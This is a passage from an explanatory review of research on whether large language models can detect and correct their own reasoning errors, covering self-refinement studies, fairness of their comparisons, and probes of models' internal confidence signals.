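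*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Christina is planning a party and has invited 16 friends. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. How much will she spend?

The model first subtracted the absent quarter of the 16 invited guests, leaving 12. It then treated 12 as the number invited, multiplied by 0.75 to get 9 bags, and answered $18, so it had subtracted the absent guests twice. When prompted to review its answer and find problems, the model calculated that 16 × 3/4 is 12 bags, or $24. A last prompt asked it to improve its answer in light of those problems, and it gave the correct answer, $24.

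The critique led to the right answer but misidentified the error. It identified the mistake as using 0.75 bags per invited guest, but that figure came from the question. The actual mistake was treating only 12 of the friends as invited. The model seems to have solved the problem again instead of finding the faulty line.

With the same prompts, GPT-3.5 changed another answer from right to wrong. The question was how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. It was then told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Its response described a mistake in the calculation, and its final answer was wrong.

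### Early successes

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a general method. A model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with all its earlier drafts and comments available. The prompts include examples of useful comments, which point out a particular fault and suggest a remedy. One such comment, on a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, said the program was slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2.

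Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 check and revise their own answers on seven tasks, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's revised replies in a conversation were preferred to its first replies by 74.6% to 25.4%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

Maths problems were the exception, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT found no fault with 94% of its solutions, although about 25% of all its solutions were wrong. Even if every solution it criticised was wrong, it caught only about 24% of the wrong ones. The gain rose to 5 points or more when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the model could correct some errors that it had failed to detect.

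*Reflexion* (2023) made outside feedback part of the method. After each attempt, the model receives a signal such as success or failure, writes a note about what went wrong, and reads the note before trying again. The reported gains were 22 percentage points on AlfWorld (a text game about household tasks), 20% on HotpotQA (a set of factual questions), and up to 11% on Python programming.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that the signal came from different places in different tasks. In games and programming, it came from the game or from running the program, and a user could get the same information. In the HotpotQA test they examined, it came from comparing the model's answer with the right one, which a user who needed to ask the model wouldn't have.

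### Taking away the right answers

Huang and colleagues tested models that had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, then repeated the process. The questions came from three sets on which earlier studies had reported large gains. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. To save money, the researchers gave the other models samples of 200 questions from each of the first two sets. GPT-4 also answered the 100 HotpotQA questions.

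For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers also repeated the earlier studies' procedure, in which the model revised an answer only if it was wrong.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
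| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

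Without access to the correct answers, no model improved on its first attempt. Some of the losses were small enough to be due to chance, such as GPT-4-Turbo's drop of half a percentage point on GSM8K with a milder prompt, or one question in 200. Other losses were very large, especially on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking a model to reconsider can push it toward one of them.

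The last column looks much better because the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers had in effect given it a checker with a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. The model also got extra guesses, so a large gain in such a test doesn't show that it checked anything. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that picked a new option at random each time it was wrong would, on average, correct half its errors within two tries. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's own 89.7%. Starting from GPT-4's 82%, it would reach 91%, well above GPT-4's 85.5%.

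Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which studies had made self-correction look better than it was. The first was a weak initial prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The initial prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the initial prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in its first drafts. With the original prompt, Self-Refine had reached only 67.0% after revision. Applying Self-Refine to the new drafts lowered their score to 75.1%.

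The second was an unequal comparison. Reviewing an answer takes extra computing, which could instead go toward generating more answers. In one method, three copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's answers over two rounds, producing nine answers in all. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but taking the most common of nine separate answers, with no criticism, raised it to 88.2%.

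### When correction works

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model, under fair conditions, corrected itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They considered a test fair if the model's first answer was the best it could give with the resources it had when revising. Letting a model search the web only when revising is therefore unfair, because it could have searched before answering. It is fair to let a model run a program it has written to see whether it works, since the program has to exist before it can be run.

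They found that correction does work in certain circumstances:

- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check the result with simple arithmetic. A model asked for politicians born in New York can check its list one name at a time.
- Reliable outside information is available, such as the result of running a program.
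- Developers have trained the model to give or use feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.

As in the localisation work described earlier, models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves. This fits Self-Refine's maths results, in which ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own answers.

Most of the work in the survey used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Llama models, which are now old. None of them was a reasoning model, though a later note in the survey mentions o1, which OpenAI trained to recognise and correct its mistakes.

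### Tests on newer models

In tests from 2026, models gained most from checking puzzles with explicit conditions, and most often lost accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they thought a second look might help. One was SAT, a kind of logic puzzle in which the model has to make each of several variables true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only means going through the list. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy before and after the model reviewed its answers.

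| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

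Every model improved on the SAT puzzles, and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. The multiple-choice results were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers there but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, which was more than a third of the answers it had initially got right.

Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easily someone could check the answers to each BBEH task. Tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger gains. Tasks that were not easy to check and did not require much reasoning, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss.

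All five models also improved on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but those gains are weaker evidence that the models were checking their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5%, but it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. A model that starts this low can improve just by changing its answers. If every question had five options, switching each answer to another option at random would raise a score of 11% to about 22%.

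In the game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. Four of the five models scored higher after reviewing their clues, but Haiku did worse. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't separating good clues from bad ones.

The tests were fairer than many earlier ones because nobody told the models whether they were right. However, Stav and colleagues didn't test whether it would have helped more to use the extra computing to answer several times and choose the most common answer.

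In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations (Corr2Cause).

| Task | Models tested | Models whose accuracy fell after revision |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

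Zhang rechecked the individual answers for only two of these 82 combinations, and the prompts and length limits varied between models, so the counts give only a rough picture.

One reason for the losses is that accurate models start with more right answers that they can change to wrong ones. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But about 89% of its answers were right at the start, so it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong.

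The wording of the instruction also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and instructions that pressed the model harder to change its answer lowered it more.

The largest gain on GSM8K in Zhang's detailed results came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Its first score was very low, given that GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% on the same problems in 2023. Asking the model to check its answers may have made up for a weak first prompt or too little room to reason, as in the unfair comparisons that Kamoi and colleagues describe. The model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

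Revising only selected answers may work better than revising all of them in some cases. Zhang trained small programs to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision gained nothing. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every program was tested on fresh questions.

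Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in these two studies but no longer among the best available, gained only about a point on the reasoning tasks. It had fewer errors to fix, and Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Gains may also be smaller because the errors strong models still make are harder to fix. Li proposed this after testing three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. In Li's account, weaker models mostly make calculation errors, while stronger ones misread the problem or choose a wrong line of reasoning.

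| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Share detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Share corrected in one attempt | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Share corrected over up to three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |
| Errors labelled as calculation errors | 22% | 62% | 37% |

DeepSeek was the most accurate model and had the lowest correction rate, but it made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them in one attempt. If its underlying correction rate were the same as that of the other two models combined, it would correct 5 or fewer about one time in eight. The difference over three rounds, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

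DeepSeek's errors may therefore have been harder to correct, but that doesn't mean they were a deeper kind of error. DeepSeek had 94% accuracy, so its errors came from a few hard problems, while the weaker models also missed many easier ones. Some of DeepSeek's 30 errors might even be correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. A better test would compare the models' errors on the same problems.

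The error labels don't help much either. The models labelled their own errors, and a model that can't find its mistake is unlikely to classify it well. DeepSeek's labels were 44% misreadings, 33% logical errors and 22% calculation errors. Those percentages fit nine errors split into 4, 3 and 2, but they don't fit any split of 30. Claude's results also count against the explanation. Claude corrected slightly more of its errors in one attempt than GPT-3.5 did, even though only 37% of its labelled errors were in calculation, compared with 62% of GPT-3.5's.

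The study gives better evidence that a model can correct errors it doesn't detect. Claude called only 10% of its wrong solutions wrong, but when told to check and correct them, it fixed 29%. Like GPT-3.5 with the gift bags, it may have reached the right answers by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 81.5% is harder to interpret because Li reports results only for wrong solutions. Without a false alarm rate, we can't rule out that GPT-3.5 tended to call any solution wrong.

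### Restarting from the last sound step

Samanta and colleagues' method has a model reason in separate steps and restart from the last sound one. They tested it with eight models, each of which looked for a faulty step only if a check had found its answer wrong.

The researchers measured how well models locate their errors by comparing where each model chose to restart with the judgments of three stronger models. About 65% of restarts kept no faulty reasoning when the reasoning was written in separate steps, compared with 42% when it was written as ordinary text. These figures are approximate because the three stronger models chose the same step only 51% of the time.

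The method's success depended mainly on what checked the answers. With a perfect verifier, a program that had the correct answers flagged wrong answers to the model. Otherwise, the model had to judge whether its own answers were right. The table averages the published results for all eight models on the five tests that appear in both sets of results.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, no correction | 40.6% |
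| Reasoning in separate steps, no correction | 48.5% |
| Separate steps, with the model checking itself | 47.4% |
| The same, with a safeguard | 49.6% |
| Separate steps, with a perfect verifier | 67.3% |

Correction raised scores by almost 19 points with a perfect verifier, but lowered them by about one point when the models checked their own answers. The models flagged 68% of their wrong answers but also 33% of their right ones. When each model checked an answer nine times and revised it only if it judged the answer wrong every time, it flagged only about 5% of right answers, but also only 35% of wrong ones. Even then, the models spoiled a larger share of their right answers than they fixed of their wrong ones.

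The safeguard was to go back to the first answer when the model called its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or when it reached the limit on attempts without accepting any answer. Revision usually did harm in both situations. With the safeguard, self-checking added about one point overall. The full method beat ordinary reasoning by 9 points, but about 8 of those came from writing in separate steps, before any correction.

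The result with a perfect verifier also includes some lucky guesses, because two of the five tests were multiple choice and the models could keep trying. But the models also gained about 18 points on the other three tests, where they had to produce an answer to a maths problem, so guessing among options can't explain most of the overall gain. Some of it could still come from having many attempts, and Samanta and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models correct themselves or just benefit from well-organised retries.

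### Where an error begins

In one of Samanta's examples, a model worked on a physics problem about how fast unstable particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector. It got the answer wrong and identified step 10 as the error. It restarted from step 9 but reached the same wrong answer, because step 10 was wrong only as a result of earlier steps. It then identified step 6, where it had set up the problem backwards, as the error, and this time the restart produced the correct answer.

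Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for such cases. A verifier that reads from the beginning usually checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and marks the first one that doesn't as the error. But a faulty step can look reasonable until later reasoning depends on it. In the gift bag problem, the model was right to multiply the number of invited guests by 0.75, but one line earlier it had wrongly identified 12 people as the invited guests.

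In their method, the verifier also checks whether each step soundly supports the next. If a step seems to follow from what came before but doesn't support what comes after, the verifier breaks that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks it again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

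These experiments tested how well models check someone else's work, because the researchers supplied the reasoning. On 400 solutions to school maths problems, the method did little better than GoV, an earlier method that reads forward through blocks of reasoning. It found the first error 0 to 6 percentage points more often, depending on which of four models did the checking.

The improvement was larger on medical reasoning, where a statement can be medically plausible even after an earlier decision has led toward the wrong diagnosis.

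| Verifier | First errors located, GoV | First errors located, new method | False alarms, GoV | False alarms, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28% | 40% | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29% | 38% | 20% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 42% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | 12% | 13% |

Three of the four verifiers also raised more false alarms, so some of their improvement may come from flagging errors more readily. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.3 70B, which located more than twice as many errors with almost no increase in false alarms. Even with the new method, no verifier located more than half of the errors.

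Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning, using sums over triangles of numbers. On the smallest triangles, Llama scored 98% with the new method and 99% with GoV. On the largest, its scores fell to 57% and 47%, so looking at what follows from a step helped more when the reasoning was longer.

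## Does a language model have an internal signal that its answer is wrong?

A language model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is wrong, and researchers can read some of this information before anyone asks the model to check its answer. But many errors don't show up in the signal, and much of it may reflect how hard a question is for any model.

### Early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and story completion. The largest model's estimates helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and it was more accurate on questions where its estimate was above 50%. Its estimates improved when the researchers first showed it several of its other answers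 to the same question.

The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They noted that a model might learn only how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones it can answer itself. As a partial check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

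### First-order and second-order confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 30%. If the program running the model always picks the most probable token, the answer will be "Sydney". If the model's confidence consists only of these probabilities, Sydney will still rank highest when the model checks its answer.

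First-order confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer, while second-order confidence comes from an evaluation at least partly independent of that signal, so it can indicate that the answer is wrong. Fleming and Daw drew this distinction in 2017 in work on how people judge their own decisions. Logan and Crump found a similar separation in typists, who seemed to monitor their keystrokes with one process and judge the text on the screen with another.

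Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that a model with only first-order confidence can't detect its errors. They compare the two kinds of confidence to recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong. Similarly, once a model has finished an answer, it can process the question and answer together, which is a different task from producing the answer.

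If a model spreads its probability over many possible answers, however, the best of them might have only a 30% chance of being right. The model could then correctly rate that answer as probably wrong, but it still couldn't rate any other answer as better.

First-order confidence can therefore be useful. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave models simple visual tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Even among images of equal difficulty, answers with a bigger difference were more likely to be right. When the model got an easy image wrong, the difference was usually small. Models that could decline to answer mostly did so when the difference was small, which raised the accuracy of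 their remaining answers to nearly 100%.

### Gemma judges its own answers

To look for second-order confidence, Kumaran and colleagues gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google. The experiment had three steps:

1. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. It saw the question and its answer again and judged whether the answer was correct, replying only "Y" or "N".
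3. It saw its verdict as well, and gave the answer it now believed was correct.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues count an endorsed right answer as a hit. If we instead count a wrong answer flagged as wrong, Gemma's hit rate was 32% and its false alarm rate was 2%. Its d′ is 1.67 either way. Gemma could therefore distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but it was strongly biased toward calling an answer right.

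Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. It flagged only about a third of its errors, but it also flagged very few right answers, so revising put few of them at risk.

The program always picked the most probable token, so the improvement didn't come from random variation between attempts. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often longer and included some. Part of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning, as in the unfair comparisons that Huang and colleagues criticised.

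Gemma also changed 328 wrong answers that it had just called correct, out of 856 wrong answers it changed in total. Like the models in Li's study, it could revise an error without first detecting it.

The probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding Gemma's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the verdict no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence scored 0.737. Stated confidence therefore contained information about the verdict that token probabilities did not.

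Even with that extra information, stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right no better than token probabilities did (AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.76).

### A verdict before the request to check

Models may form their confidence well before they report it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) concluded that a model automatically evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it if someone later asks for a confidence rating.

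Kumaran and colleagues looked for the same stored evaluation in the checking step. They recorded Gemma's activity at the line break between its answer and the instruction to check it. A language model processes text in order, so this activity can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction that follows.

They trained a probe to predict Gemma's verdict from this activity. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best combination of other measures, which included token probabilities and stated confidence.

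| What the researchers predicted | Other measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on any answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict on a wrong answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |

These scores measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answer, and Gemma labeled most of its wrong answers as correct. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. The verdict was largely determined before Gemma processed the request for it.

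A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed Gemma's activity and measured the effect on 1,000 questions. They replaced the input for each token of the answer with an average from other answers, which hid the answer Gemma was supposed to judge. Gemma's d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activity at the line break alone, about halfway through the network's layers, and d′ rose to 0.89. Restoring it one token later had no effect, even though a probe could detect the verdict there too.

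In a second test, they left the answer intact and erased the information at particular points. Erasing it at the line break made no difference. Erasing it at the last token of the answer, in one of the middle layers, lowered d′ to 0.82, and erasing it at both points lowered d′ to 0.31. Activity at the line break can therefore drive the verdict, but Gemma has a second copy of much of the same information. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave similar results.

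### Which errors the model can fix

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not it had flagged the original answer. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. Even combined with token probabilities, they did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.475).

A probe trained at the line break to predict success scored 0.614, which is better than chance but too weak to help much in deciding which answers to revise.

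The corresponding figure for Qwen was 0.679, compared with 0.575 for its other measures. On a different task, where Gemma labeled how two statements were related, the probe reached 0.862. But a probe trained on one task performed close to chance on the other. The activity that predicts a successful correction seems to differ between tasks, so there is no evidence yet of a general signal for errors the model can fix.

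Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could judge answers it hadn't produced. For 1,929 of the questions, they had GPT-4o write three wrong answers, which the prompt attributed to a "candidate".

| Wrong answer | Share Gemma flagged as wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 41% | 1.78 |
| Plausible alternative | 69% | 2.57 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 89% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated to the question | 98% | 5.08 |

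Gemma was worst at detecting its own errors, but this doesn't show that it judged them more leniently. The wrong answers from other sources differed from Gemma's, and some were absurd. Gemma's own errors also came only from questions it had failed, whereas it could correctly answer most of the questions behind the other wrong answers. When it rejected one of GPT-4o's answers, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time. Tsui's method, which places the same error in either the model's turn or the user's, is a better test of whether authorship matters.

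### Truth, or readiness to stand by an answer?

The second signal may reflect whether the model will stick to an answer more than whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models, including four reasoning models, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

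Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The gap was about as large for reasoning models as for the others. Token probabilities, where available, predicted the choice and whether the answer was right about equally well.

Even if a model's confidence were purely an estimate of whether its answer is true, it would predict whether the model gives or withholds the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 50%. Its confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, but not which are correct, because some answers rated 40% are right and some rated 80% are wrong.

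To test this explanation in the non-reasoning models, Kumaran removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted whether the answer was right (0.49). If stated confidence had contained extra evidence about the truth, the remainder should have predicted correctness too. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer, which is less plausible for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

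Probes of Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. They used the model's activity just after it answered, before the text had mentioned withholding answers. One probe predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66.

An evaluation can be partly independent of the process that chose the answer without being more accurate. Second-order confidence lets a model reject its own answer, but the model may still reject correct answers and keep wrong ones.

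### Does a model know its own abilities?

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reveals anything specific to that model. They gave 20 models questions from six tests and, before each attempt, asked the model whether it could answer the question. After a success, they also asked some models whether they could have succeeded with less information.

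On each test, researchers asked a typical model the first question 20 times and used its share of "yes" replies to predict whether it would succeed. They compared this with the average of all the models' replies.

| Test | Model | AUROC of the model's own judgment | AUROC of all models' average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
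| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Competition maths | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The average over many models predicted a model's success better than the model itself did in every row but one, where the two were nearly equal. But averaging cancels out individual models' mistakes, so the average could predict better even if each model had some information about its own abilities.

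Moran and Whiting therefore compared models in pairs, testing whether a model that said it could answer a question did better than one that said it couldn't. They used a correlation that is 0 if confidence doesn't predict which model will do better and 1 if it predicts this perfectly. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad maths and 0.072 for competition maths. On every test except competition maths, even this small correlation vanished when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

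The exception arose because reasoning models often began solving a maths problem when the researchers asked whether they could solve it. Their replies then reflected how the attempt had gone, so they weren't predictions made before trying. The relationship appeared mainly in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, and wasn't statistically significant between two reasoning models.

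### How both results can hold

Moran and Whiting mostly asked models about questions the models hadn't tried yet, while Gemma evaluated a finished answer, which itself provides evidence of whether it is correct. In Kumaran's study of Gemma 4, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had answered, predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.53 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.66 just after the answer. A model may be poor at predicting whether it will succeed but still detect that its answer doesn't fit the question.

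Noticing a wrong answer doesn't require knowledge that only one model has. A model that has just answered "Sydney" might reject the answer because it has also learned facts about Canberra, and another model could reject it for the same reason. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that their signal didn't just measure how hard the question was for Gemma. They asked Gemma each question 20 times to see how reliably it knew the answer, and the activity that predicted this reliability was almost unrelated to the activity that predicted its verdict. But they didn't test whether another model's activity would have predicted the errors equally well.

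Models may also contain some information about their own abilities that doesn't show up in comparisons over ordinary questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activity as it processed the question, and others used another model's. Over whole tests, the two kinds of probe usually predicted about equally well.

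However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. So a probe that perfectly predicted one model's success on factual questions would also predict another's with about 80% accuracy, without any information specific to the second model.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now predicted its success better than the other model's activity did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On maths problems it still had no advantage. The researchers suggest that a model's own activity is more useful on factual questions because each model retrieves its own stored facts. This result fits the small advantage for self-prediction that Kadavath and colleagues found.

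This is consistent with Moran and Whiting, who studied what models say rather than their internal activity and also found that models don't use all the information they have. On three of the six tests, a simple program that counted features of a model's reasoning about its confidence, including words like "stuck" and "guess", predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no judgment.

### Errors in longer reasoning

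Most of these experiments used short answers. In a long chain of reasoning, an error signal would be more useful if it appeared early or showed which step was wrong.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on the activity of language models while the models solved maths problems. For Qwen2.5 3B, a probe applied at the end of a solution predicted whether the solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87).

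The probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 using activity from the first step alone, though this figure comes from only 89 solutions. A classifier using the words of the first step scored 0.590. Because the signal appeared early, the probe may have been detecting hard problems rather than errors. The researchers checked this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores in three of four models and barely higher scores in the fourth. Each comparison used at most 24 problems.

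A stronger classifier might also predict correctness better from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Before the model stated an answer, a probe of its internal activity predicted whether that answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A basic classifier given the question and the first 48 tokens scored 0.641, but a language model trained on the same text did about as well as the probe across different questions. The probe retained some of its signal when comparing two answers to the same question, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

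Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways to use their signal to improve accuracy, with little success:

- Shifting the model's activity away from the pattern associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.
- With 12 solutions to each problem, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave Qwen2.5 3B an accuracy of 62%, compared with 75% for choosing the most common answer.
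- Having the model try again lowered its accuracy from 60% to 57%. Even when it retried only the answers that were actually wrong, it reached just 61%.
- Copying activity from a right solution into a new attempt lowered accuracy, in one version to zero.

In Gemma, by contrast, restoring activity at the line break brought back much of the model's ability to judge answers. The experiments had different aims. Restoring a signal that an answer is wrong can let a model judge the answer wrong again, but solving the problem takes more than that judgment.

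Hidden-state probes had a smaller advantage over text-based classifiers in a larger test on harder problems. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Their probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

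The researchers also restarted the models from various points in each failed solution to see whether they could still reach the right answer. Some problems were beyond the model from the start. In other solutions, the model lost the ability to recover at a particular step, and in others it could still have recovered at the end. For the 8B model, the probe flagged 53% of solutions that were still recoverable at the end, but only 19% of those that a particular step had made unrecoverable. A probe trained differently on the same activity flagged a larger share of the unrecoverable solutions instead, so the difference depended on how the probe was trained.

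Locating the decisive step was harder. It typically came 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guessed a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. No single probe beat the rule. An average of five probes did, but only for the 4B model under one of two training methods, which suggests that the model's activity holds a little information about the location. The researchers identified the decisive steps from only 4 to 16 restarts at each tested point, so errors in those labels may have hidden more of this information.

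## How do people and models compare on the same tests?

On the few tests given to both, people and language models judged their own answers about equally well, and both tended to be overconfident. They differed most after finishing a task, when people often revised their score estimates in the right direction while some models became more overconfident.

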